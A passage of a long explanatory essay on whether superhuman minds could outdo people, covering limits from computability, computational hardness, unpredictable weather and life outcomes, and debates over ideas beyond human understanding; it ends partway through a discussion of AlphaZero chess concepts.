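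Suppose someone claims to have a program H that can always tell whether a program will stop. We can write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D runs forever, D stops. Either way, H is wrong about D. The proof doesn't depend on speed or memory, so it applies to every computer. But it doesn't show that any particular question is unanswerable, and someone may still settle the one about even numbers.

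Kurt Gödel proved the related result that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people escape this limit because they can see that such statements are true. If so, human minds could do something no computer can. But to see that such a statement is true, a person has to know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody has shown that people can know this about the whole of their own reasoning.

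*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves the narrower result that people can answer some questions that an AI system can't, if the system never gives a wrong answer and people rightly trust it. The system is allowed to say that it doesn't know. Suppose we write a program that asks the system whether the program itself will stop. The program runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops otherwise. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the system has to say that it doesn't know. The program then stops, as anyone who trusts the system could have predicted.

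The gap between that system and the people watching it is real, but it comes from their position as observers, not from a special human power. A second AI system could make the same prediction. If a program were built in the same way around the answers of a careful, trustworthy person, that person could not predict it correctly, but a machine could.

### Ideal reasoning is hard too

Bayesian inference is the standard ideal of learning from evidence. The reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. A Bayesian network represents what the reasoner knows as variables, such as diseases and symptoms, and how each depends on others. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode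 a problem like the caterer's.

Suppose she tosses a coin for each dish. The probability that the resulting menu pleases everyone is above zero only if at least one possible menu does. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore quickly tell her whether such a menu exists. If exactly one of the 2⁶⁰ menus pleases everyone, they would have to distinguish a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ from zero.

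A rough estimate might seem much easier, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard in general too. The caterer can see why if she gives the coin tosses to an assistant in another room. He picks a menu at random and also tosses one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, he shouts when the menu pleases everyone. If it lands tails, he shouts only when the menu has no dishes at all. She hears a shout. If no menu pleases everyone, the coin can't have landed heads. If k menus do, the probability of heads is

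k/(k + 1),

which is at least one half. An estimate that is off by 0.2 would still tell her whether a perfect menu exists.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that the hardness result for approximate Bayesian inference is for networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They found a fast randomized method for networks without such extreme probabilities.

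Interpreting a single piece of evidence can also be hard. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers decisions with only a few options and a few possible states of the world. For example, a regulator has to approve or reject a drug that may be safe or unsafe. The regulator knows the test result and exactly how the trial and the laboratory produced it, but still has to work out how likely that result would be if the drug were safe and if it were unsafe. Liu proves that, unless one action is best in every state, no fast method makes the best choice for every possible way of producing results. The proof assumes that P differs from a larger class called PP, which must be true if P differs from NP.

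Settling for less than the best choice helps surprisingly little. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one 4. The regulator can ignore the test and always approve, which guarantees her 40% of the best payoff. If P differs from NP, no fast method without random choices can guarantee her 41% for every possible test result. She can also ignore the test and toss a coin, which raises the guaranteed average to 70%. Under a similar assumption, no fast method can guarantee a higher average.

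The regulator can do much better if she only needs a good average payoff and the test has a moderate number of possible results. She can simulate the trial many times for each kind of drug and count how often each result appears. Liu proves that, with high probability, this method gets the regulator as close as she likes to the best average payoff. Liu also says that evidence produced in particular ways may be easy to interpret.

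Many cognitive scientists describe thinking as Bayesian inference and say that the brain copes with the difficulty of exact inference by approximating. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply that approximation alone is not enough. For example, finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability is at least some fixed value between 0 and 1.

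Modellers may find this hard to believe because their approximate programs often run quickly and work well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that this happens only on some kinds of problem, and that a theory of the mind has to specify which. For instance, even exact inference is fast if the network's connections are close enough to the shape of a tree. They see this requirement as a way to improve Bayesian theories, not a reason to abandon them.

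If they are right, people reason well about faces or other people's motives because those problems have structure that the brain can use. That fits the ancestral reading, on which evolution adapted the mind to our ancestors' problems. Other minds could still do better on problems with a different structure, which human shortcuts may miss.

### Why no short program predicts everything

Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that prediction has a limit even for a machine with unlimited time and memory. A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each digit before it appears. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

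For any predictor p, we can write a program that runs p and then outputs the opposite digit. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, although the program is only slightly longer than p. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. It follows that if p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

complexity of p ≥ n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had devised an elegant ideal predictor that learns every sequence a computer can produce, but no computer can run it.

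Legg also shows that the sequences that need a complex predictor are very unusual. A simple predictor can learn a sequence that repeats a block of a million random bits, even though the shortest program for that sequence is about a million bits long. One short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences it can't learn take so long to compute that we are unlikely ever to meet one.

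That short predictor is too slow to be useful in practice, however. To predict the 31st digit, it runs every program of up to 30 bits for 2³¹ steps, which could take 146 years at a billion steps a second. If the predictor has to be fast, the original argument applies again, because a program can compute the opposite of the predictor's guess in only slightly more time than the predictor takes to make it.

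So no short recipe can predict everything, but a larger mind can learn to predict more sequences than a smaller one. Legg proves that for every n, some predictor learns to predict all sequences of complexity up to n, and that its own complexity need be only slightly more than n. He also shows that above a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, it is impossible to prove that any particular predictor has this ability. Designers would therefore have to find very powerful predictors by experiment, as evolution and neural network training already do.

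### From hardness to a low ceiling

The investment firm Pebblebed argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hard problems will probably limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. Walsh (2016) makes the argument more cautiously in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He says that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows even faster, but he grants that much of the theory is about worst cases and that AI often solves such problems with heuristics.

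In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern lays out the argument that computational hardness prevents any mind from being much more capable than people, and rejects nearly every step of it. The argument is that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so anyone can solve only small versions of them. Even the best possible mind would therefore solve only slightly larger versions than people do, and would gain only slightly more by doing so.

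A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and most real cases have structure that makes them easier. Gwern quotes results from a 2012 study in which a program solved a satellite-planning problem with 19.89 million yes-or-no variables in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible combinations has about six million digits. Other programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 places, and a tour of 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) explains that deciding whether a neural network can fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-complete, even for a network with two hidden units and one output. Engineers still routinely train networks with billions of connections, because they need only a good fit on real data.

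Solving slightly larger problems can also bring a large advantage. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so making a machine that searches every line a million times faster lets it look only about four moves further ahead (two by each player). Skipping lines that can't affect the choice may double that to eight. Eight moves is small compared with the length of a game, but looking that much further ahead than an opponent is usually decisive. Gwern calculates from 2016 ratings that the best program of that year would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Programs did not need a perfect method to become this strong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) observes that DeepMind's program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without discovering any secret shortcut to winning.

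*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far, though, in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. Codes are hard to break in ordinary cases because their designers try to remove any structure an attacker could use. Trying every 128-bit key at a million billion keys a second would take about 10¹⁶ years. Nobody has proved that no quicker way exists, but a superintelligence might well be unable to read a well-encrypted message. It might still get the message by other means, as intelligence agencies do when they tap cables or steal keys.

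Hardness results are also a poor guide to how minds compare with one another. If the caterer chooses her menu by coin tosses, she pleases seven-eighths of her guests on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, if P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee even slightly more on every guest list that has a perfect menu. By this standard, the best possible mind is hardly better than a child tossing a coin, but on real guest lists a good program would often find a menu that pleases everyone, and the child almost never would. Hardness rules out a mind that can solve everything, but it allows minds far better than the child, and it doesn't show where people fall in that range. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

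## How far the world can be predicted

Better heuristics help only if the evidence they need exists. A mind that could solve the caterer's problem instantly still wouldn't know which guests will fall ill before the party. When data are scarce, or the future depends on details nobody has measured, more thought can't supply the missing information.

### When ignoring evidence helps

Suppose a baker wants to predict how many loaves she will sell each day next week. Each day of the week has a true average, which typically differs from the overall average by 8 loaves. Sales vary around the day's true average by about 20 loaves, for reasons she can't foresee. She can predict each day's sales from past sales on the same day of the week, or use one average for all seven days.

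Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the error that would remain even if she knew every weekday's true average, which here is 20² = 400. Bias is how far off her method would be on average if she repeated it with many different sets of past sales. Variance measures how much its predictions would change from one set to another. After four weeks, each weekday average has no bias but uses only four days, so its variance is 400/4 = 100. The single average uses all 28 days, so its variance is 400/28 ≈ 14, but ignoring the weekday adds 8² = 64 in squared bias.

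| Method | Bias² + variance after 4 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the same weekday | 100 | 7.7 |
| One average for every day | 78 | 65 |
| Best mixture of the two | **51** | **7.1** |

If she had to choose between the two averages, she should ignore the weekday when she has four weeks of data but use it when she has a year. With four weeks of data, ignoring the weekday gives her a typical error of 22 loaves. Knowing the weekday averages perfectly would reduce that only to 20, so a much better learner would gain little here.

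Psychologists have found cases in which ignoring evidence helps. Take-the-best is a rule for comparing two things by checking clues from most to least reliable and stopping at the first one on which they differ. To guess which of two schools has more dropouts, someone might compare attendance, and look at test scores only if attendance is the same. Collins's *Model complexity* describes a 1999 study in which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, on 20 topics, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. On the data used to set up the methods, regression got 77% of comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On new cases, take-the-best got 71% right and regression got 68%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

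In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) conclude that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. A simple rule has more bias, but it has less variance because it ignores much of the noise in a small sample. This might seem to suggest that human shortcuts are already close to the best possible.

But the baker does better still with the mixture, which after four weeks gives the weekday average 43% of the weight. She doesn't need that exact figure, because any weight up to about 85% beats ignoring the weekday. Parpart, Jones and Love (2017) found something similar for heuristics in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They had shown in *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference* that certain Bayesian models turn into take-the-best, or into counting the clues on each side, as their prior assumptions become extremely strong. Models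 with assumptions of intermediate strength did better in all their simulations, so giving information less weight was better than discarding it. Take-the-best had beaten a form of regression that neither discards information nor reduces its weight.

A large mind doesn't necessarily read too much into accidents either. A neural network can do well on new cases even if it has more adjustable connections than examples, and so could fit any accident in its data. Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained such networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorized the labels. Networks of the same design still did well on new pictures after training on correct labels. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases can rise until the model is just large enough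 to fit every example, and then fall again. One likely reason is that training tends to find the smoother of the many patterns that fit, though researchers still disagree about the details. The contests are good evidence that fitting a small sample too closely is a mistake, but they don't show that a small mind has an advantage.

### Errors that double

More data would reduce the baker's bias and variance but not the noise. In the weather, much of the noise comes from small errors that grow. If a measurement is off by e₀ and the error doubles every d days, the error after t days is e₀ × 2^(t/d). A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, so the forecast horizon is

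T = d × log₂(E/e₀).

If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days (2 × log₂ 1,000) to the range of a weather forecast. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 40. The same logarithm limited what the caterer gained from a faster computer, but a faster computer would help here only if it led to better measurements or a better model of the weather.

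The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather may be even less predictable than this formula suggests, because errors grow faster at small scales. A gust changes in seconds, a thunderstorm within an hour and a large storm system over days. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 5 days to spread to a storm system from features half its size. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size multiplies the time by about 0.63. Measuring features half as large therefore adds 5 days to the forecast, the next halving adds 3.1, and the one after that adds 2.0. However many times the meteorologists halve the size, the total can't exceed

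5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Ten halvings, which make the measurements about a thousand times finer, already give 13.4 days.

The usual estimate is that the real atmosphere can be predicted about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Lorenz's own model left out important processes, and he later accepted that it was a poor basis for an exact figure. In newer simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Another study found that cutting errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

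Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI model trained on decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring GraphCast's forecast closer to the actual weather. This reduced the squared error at ten days by an average of 86%. When they adjusted the starting conditions of 61 forecasts to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

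Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's flaws. When they used the same starting conditions in another AI model, the error fell by at most 21%.

GraphCast may also be too stable to test Lorenz's argument. The version used in the experiment divides the world into squares about 110 kilometres wide at the equator, so it can't represent the small features in which errors grow fastest. Selz and Craig found in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) that an AI model failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, so anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the weather has no limit of predictability. Researchers are still discussing whether this is a flaw or an advantage,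 as in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). The GraphCast experiment is a reason to doubt that two weeks is an exact limit for the largest weather patterns, but it is weak evidence that any mind could forecast a month ahead in practice.

### Predicting how children turn out

People's lives may be even harder to predict than the weather. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well life outcomes can be predicted. It used data from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from interviews, tests and home visits between birth and age 9.

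The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The 160 teams that made valid entries could see these outcomes for half of the families. The organizers kept back the rest and used part of it for the final scores. They scored each entry by

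R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of always guessing the average),

where the average comes from the families whose outcomes the teams could see. A perfect entry scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

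However, a low R² can be misleading for rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose half of all families had a 2% risk of eviction and half had a 10% risk. Someone who knew every family's exact risk would get an R² of only 0.03, because most high-risk families would not be evicted. But a charity that visited only high-risk families would reach about 1.7 times as many families facing eviction as one that made the same number of visits at random.

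The six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. The child's height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but a model using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did equally well.

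Outcomes that concerned only a parent were easier to predict than ones that concerned only the child, with medians of 0.11 and 0.02. Adults' lives may be more settled. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar difference among scientists, whose careers are harder to predict when they are junior. Cantrell and colleagues tested only standard methods, not newer ones such as language models, so their results don't show what the best methods of 2026 could do.

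Other kinds of data, such as short essays, may also contain information that thousands of survey answers leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that language models could predict cognitive ability and education from essays in a sample of people born in Britain in 1958.

### Why the predictions failed

Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the Challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They chose many of these families because the children's grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. Each family's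 main interviewer did not know how the child had done.

Lundberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data, and it corresponds to the baker's noise. Learning error comes from misjudging the average outcome for those people, and it combines bias and variance.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age 9. One girl, called Bella in the study, had a stable childhood until her father died and her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles was predicted to have grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games.

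Other children differed in ways that the survey could have recorded but didn't. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grades were much better than predicted. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest available answer, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

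Stories like these are weak evidence about causes, because almost any family can find an event that seems to explain a surprising result. But they make it plausible that many different things matter, each in only a few lives. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

Adding questions can also increase learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible kinds of family, so every family in the study could be different. With only 1,000 variables and interactions only between pairs, researchers would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from about 2,000 families. More families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. Someone who already understood which variables matter would need fewer families, but Lundberg and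 colleagues see no sign that anyone does.

### Four million people and one good question

A contest in the Netherlands tested prediction with far more data. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on government records of about four million people. Others used survey responses from 987 people, who were asked, among other things, whether and when they intended to have children.

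Sivak and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The best F1 score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the government records. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the survey model also had the smaller squared error when both models made predictions for the same people. A simple model that used only the question about intentions scored 0.64. With the government records, training on more than about 100,000 people brought almost no further gain, so millions of additional records improved prediction less than that one question did.

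Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any prediction could reach. They simulated people whose chances of having a child depended only on age, partnership and intentions, and added randomness in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. The best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the government records, depending on how many births result from contraceptive failure. Both ranges are well above the best results of the contest.

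This ceiling is only a rough guide to how much predictions could improve. It leaves out other kinds of chance, such as unexpected break-ups, and including them would lower it. But the simulation also treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, and medical tests could reveal some of these. Different data may therefore reduce error that is irreducible with the data at hand.

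### What a better reasoner could still do

A superhuman reasoner with only the Fragile Families data would probably not have predicted the children's grades much better than the teams did. Many teams using different methods reached similar scores, so it seems unlikely that they all missed a large pattern in the data, although nobody has measured how much of the remaining error was learning error. Human researchers with computers may already be close to the best possible performance on this task. This supports the view that human minds are near a ceiling for predicting distant events in people's lives from fixed data, but not for reasoning in general.

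In most real situations, a reasoner can collect more data. A better reasoner could work out which question to ask, such as the Dutch survey's question about intentions, or measure again as events unfold. The baker could ask her customers to order a day ahead, which would remove much of the noise that studying past sales cannot remove.

It could also run experiments, which can show what to do even when it is almost impossible to predict what will happen to any one person. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 60%. If half of the patients receive it, knowing who did gives an R² of only 0.01 for predicting who recovers. Yet a trial with about 400 patients in each group would detect the difference about 80% of the time, and treating 10,000 people would produce about 1,000 extra recoveries.

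Small advantages in prediction also add up over many decisions. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead. An insurer, an investor, or a person or AI system in a forecasting contest can profit from an edge of this size.

People can also make an outcome more predictable by acting on it. Nobody can forecast the temperature outside on a particular day three months from now, but anyone with a working thermostat can forecast the temperature indoors. This requires some control over the outcome, which even a very intelligent agent may lack, and it works only for changes that someone can notice and reverse in time. Monitoring could not have brought back Bella's father. But Charles's mother didn't need to predict, when he was nine, what would happen to his grades. She saw them fall and stopped him from working in the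 basement, and they recovered.

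## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

A better question helps only someone who can understand the answer. A machine could understand better than people in two ways. It could do what people do, only faster and on a larger scale, like an accountant who finishes a year's books in a minute. Or it could grasp ideas that no person could, much as people grasp prime numbers and rats do not. The larger brains Wolfram describes, with their more abstract concepts, might be superior in the second way. If only the first way is possible, people could in principle follow anything a machine discovered.

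### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks only the first way is possible. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his answer that if a brain's capacity means its speed and memory, we can add to both with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning they can explain anything that has an explanation.

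His case has roughly five steps:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. A universal computer can imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes.
3. Brains are physical objects, so a universal computer can do whatever any mind does.
4. A person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of any program.
5. A person can therefore understand any explanation that any other mind can understand.

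Turing proved the first step in 1936 for the machines he defined, which he modelled on a person calculating by hand. The second step is a claim about physics that fits the known laws well. Deutsch argues for the fifth step but doesn't prove it, because carrying out a calculation is different from understanding it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extremely fast. A person with an infinite notebook and infinite time could probably compute one of its enormous values, but this has little to do with understanding the result. Similarly, someone could work through a program that understands quantum theory, one instruction at a time, and never learn what the theory is about.

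Deutsch argues in *The Fabric of Reality* that understanding a fact takes an explanation, not just a formula. By his own standard, then, a mind's ability to run any computation isn't enough to show that it can understand everything. He also needs it to be true that a mind able to explain anything at all can reach every explanation. People have explained the light of stars and the structure of atoms, though understanding these things did nothing to help their ancestors survive. This is good evidence that human explanation reaches very far, but not that it reaches everywhere.

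Deutsch also argues that if some part of the world were beyond our understanding even with the help of computers, we would be back to believing in the supernatural. This doesn't follow, because quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees and isn't supernatural. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but that assumes what he set out to show.

An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch about people who can't do some ordinary tasks. He answered that brain damage can be a hardware fault, but that a difficulty affecting 24% of the population must lie in the software. But a limit can be common and still come from the hardware. Short-sightedness affects more than 24% of adults in many countries and comes from the shape of the eye.

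### Problems and mysteries

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that minds, like bodies, come in different kinds with different limits. He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, but electrons exist anyway. He also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, and so could never think of atoms, though it might notice that something about matter needed explaining.

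McGinn thinks people can't understand how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he sees only two ways to look for that property, and neither seems able to find it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain shows us cells and electrical signals, and explaining those leads only to more things of the same kind. He adds that a full theory of consciousness would have to cover bats, and that anyone who understood it would know what it is like to find things by echo. People can't know this, any more than someone born blind can know what red looks like.

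The bat argument assumes that understanding how a brain produces an experience requires being able to imagine the experience. But a theory might explain why certain brain processes go with certain experiences even if its readers could not imagine some of those experiences. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects more generally that cognitive closure is an intuition, as McGinn acknowledges, and that it takes no account of the sciences whose limits he wants to draw. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, that would be only one subject humans cannot understand, and a machine might be unable to understand it too.

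The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which will always elude them. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), he discusses David Hume's remark that Isaac Newton had revealed some of nature's secrets but left its ultimate ones hidden. Newton's law describes how the Sun attracts the Earth across empty space, but Newton thought it absurd that anything could act at a distance. Chomsky writes in an essay on chomsky.info that Newton spent the rest of his life looking for a way around this absurdity. Chomsky concludes that some features of the material world are real even though they are "inconceivable to us".

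Gravity also shows how hard it is to tell a mystery from an unsolved problem. In 1915, 228 years after Newton published his law, Einstein replaced attraction at a distance with the curvature of space and time. In his theory, gravitational disturbances spread no faster than light. Anyone who called action at a distance a permanent mystery in 1900 would have been wrong within 15 years. But Chomsky could answer that people can't picture curved space-time either.

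Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply to McGinn that limits on what people find intuitive are separate from limits on what they can understand. People may be unable to find a theory intuitive and still be able to state, test and use it. Physicists are in this position with curved space-time and quantum theory, and it would be odd to say that they don't understand these ideas at all. But a limit on intuition can put people at a disadvantage. A mind that found curved space-time intuitive might see immediately what takes a physicist a week of algebra to work out.

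### Is language the limit?

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert asks whether there are ideas that people can't conceive of. This is narrower than asking what people can't know. Nobody will ever find out how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. Gödel's unprovable statements don't count either, because people can describe this limit on proof and prove that it exists.

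Wolpert's example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that finds its way by following chemicals. It can't conceive of a question, let alone answer one about the universe. Wolpert asks whether our minds lack some tool of thought as basic as the ability to conceive of a question.

One of his arguments is statistical. Every other species on Earth, out of billions, has lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all N cases so far have gone one way, the chance that the next one does too is

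(N + 1)/(N + 2),

which for a billion species is almost 1. Wolpert calls this crude, and it is weaker than that. Before anyone had invented algebra, the same rule would have made it almost certain that humans never could, since no other species had.

Wolpert's argument from the form of mathematics is better. Every mathematical statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and a proof is a finite series of such strings. Human language has the same form, and people developed it largely for talking to one another. Wolpert thinks it would be remarkable luck if a tool developed for that purpose also fitted the deepest structure of reality. He suggests that an ant able to describe the world only in scent trails might likewise think that scent trails fitted that structure.

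The comparison is a good reason not to assume that our mathematics captures everything. But the limit of finite strings seems to apply to every finite mind, including any AI that runs on an ordinary computer. If a mind can be in only a finite number of states, someone could number the states and write each of its thoughts as a string. Wolpert mentions hypothetical computers that could compute things that Turing machines can't, but nobody knows how to build one.

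A finite string can also describe something infinite. Some logicians study systems whose sentences are infinitely long, and write their results in finite sentences. Wolpert replies that finite definitions only refer to the infinite structures, which no human mind can hold. That is true, but a finite definition is often enough to prove things about an infinite structure. Nobody can write out every digit of π, yet a proof of about a page shows that the digits never settle into a repeating block.

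Wolpert accepts that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so by its own argument it may be missing something. He compares this to mathematicians after Gödel, who can't prove that their axioms are free of contradictions but still use them. This is a fair defence of asking whether some ideas are inconceivable to us, but it doesn't make it more likely that such ideas exist.

### Pencil, paper and a billion steps

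People rarely have to understand something unaided. Notation, instruments and collaboration have already let them understand things that no one could have grasped alone. Wolpert accepts that such aids have greatly enlarged our original abilities but doubts that they have given us any wholly new ones.

Enlarging an ability can change what people can think about, though. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, but one of them can be a word that stands for a great deal. Suppose each definition in a subject combines four from the level below. After 15 levels, a single word stands for 4¹⁵ basic items, or about a billion. Mathematics works somewhat like this, so a student can use the word "integral" without thinking about everything behind it.

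Collaboration further extends what people can understand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries, fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about 100 authors. Very few people, if any, have read all of it. People understand the proof in the sense that at least one person has understood each part. But a connection between two parts is easy to miss if nobody knows both, and a machine that could read the whole proof would have a better chance of finding it.

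The universality of computation is even less help with longer arguments. Suppose a proof has a billion steps, each easy enough to check in one second. Reading it would take

10⁹ seconds ≈ 32 years

without sleep, or 95 years at eight hours a day. A machine a million times faster would need 17 minutes. Deutsch's position allows for this, since he grants that minds differ in speed and memory. But a difference in speed alone can then decide which proofs someone finishes in a lifetime.

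A thousand people sharing the work and reading without a break could check the whole proof in 12 days. Each would then know that a million steps were correct, but not why the theorem was true. A person who relies on proof-checking software doesn't learn why the theorem is true either.

Better definitions might shorten the proof to something a person could follow. With perfectly regular material, those 15 levels would be enough. But a short version may not exist. For axioms rich enough for arithmetic, no computable formula can use the length of a theorem to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If there were one, a program could find out whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length, and Turing's work rules out such a program. Some theorems that can be stated in a few lines must therefore have only extremely long proofs from those axioms. New axioms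 can shorten some of these proofs, but someone has to find the axioms and have a reason to believe them.

So there could be truths that people can state and check but never understand, even if Deutsch is right that nothing is beyond human understanding in principle. The answers to the most famous open problems may not be among them. Nobody knows how many important theorems have no readable proof.

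### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Wolpert proposes finding out what people can't conceive by asking more intelligent successors, perhaps AI systems. Researchers have tried a small version of this in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself, so its ideas did not come from human teachers. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be found in the program's internal activity.

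In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They began with positions where one version of AlphaZero preferred a different move from a clearly weaker version, because these positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

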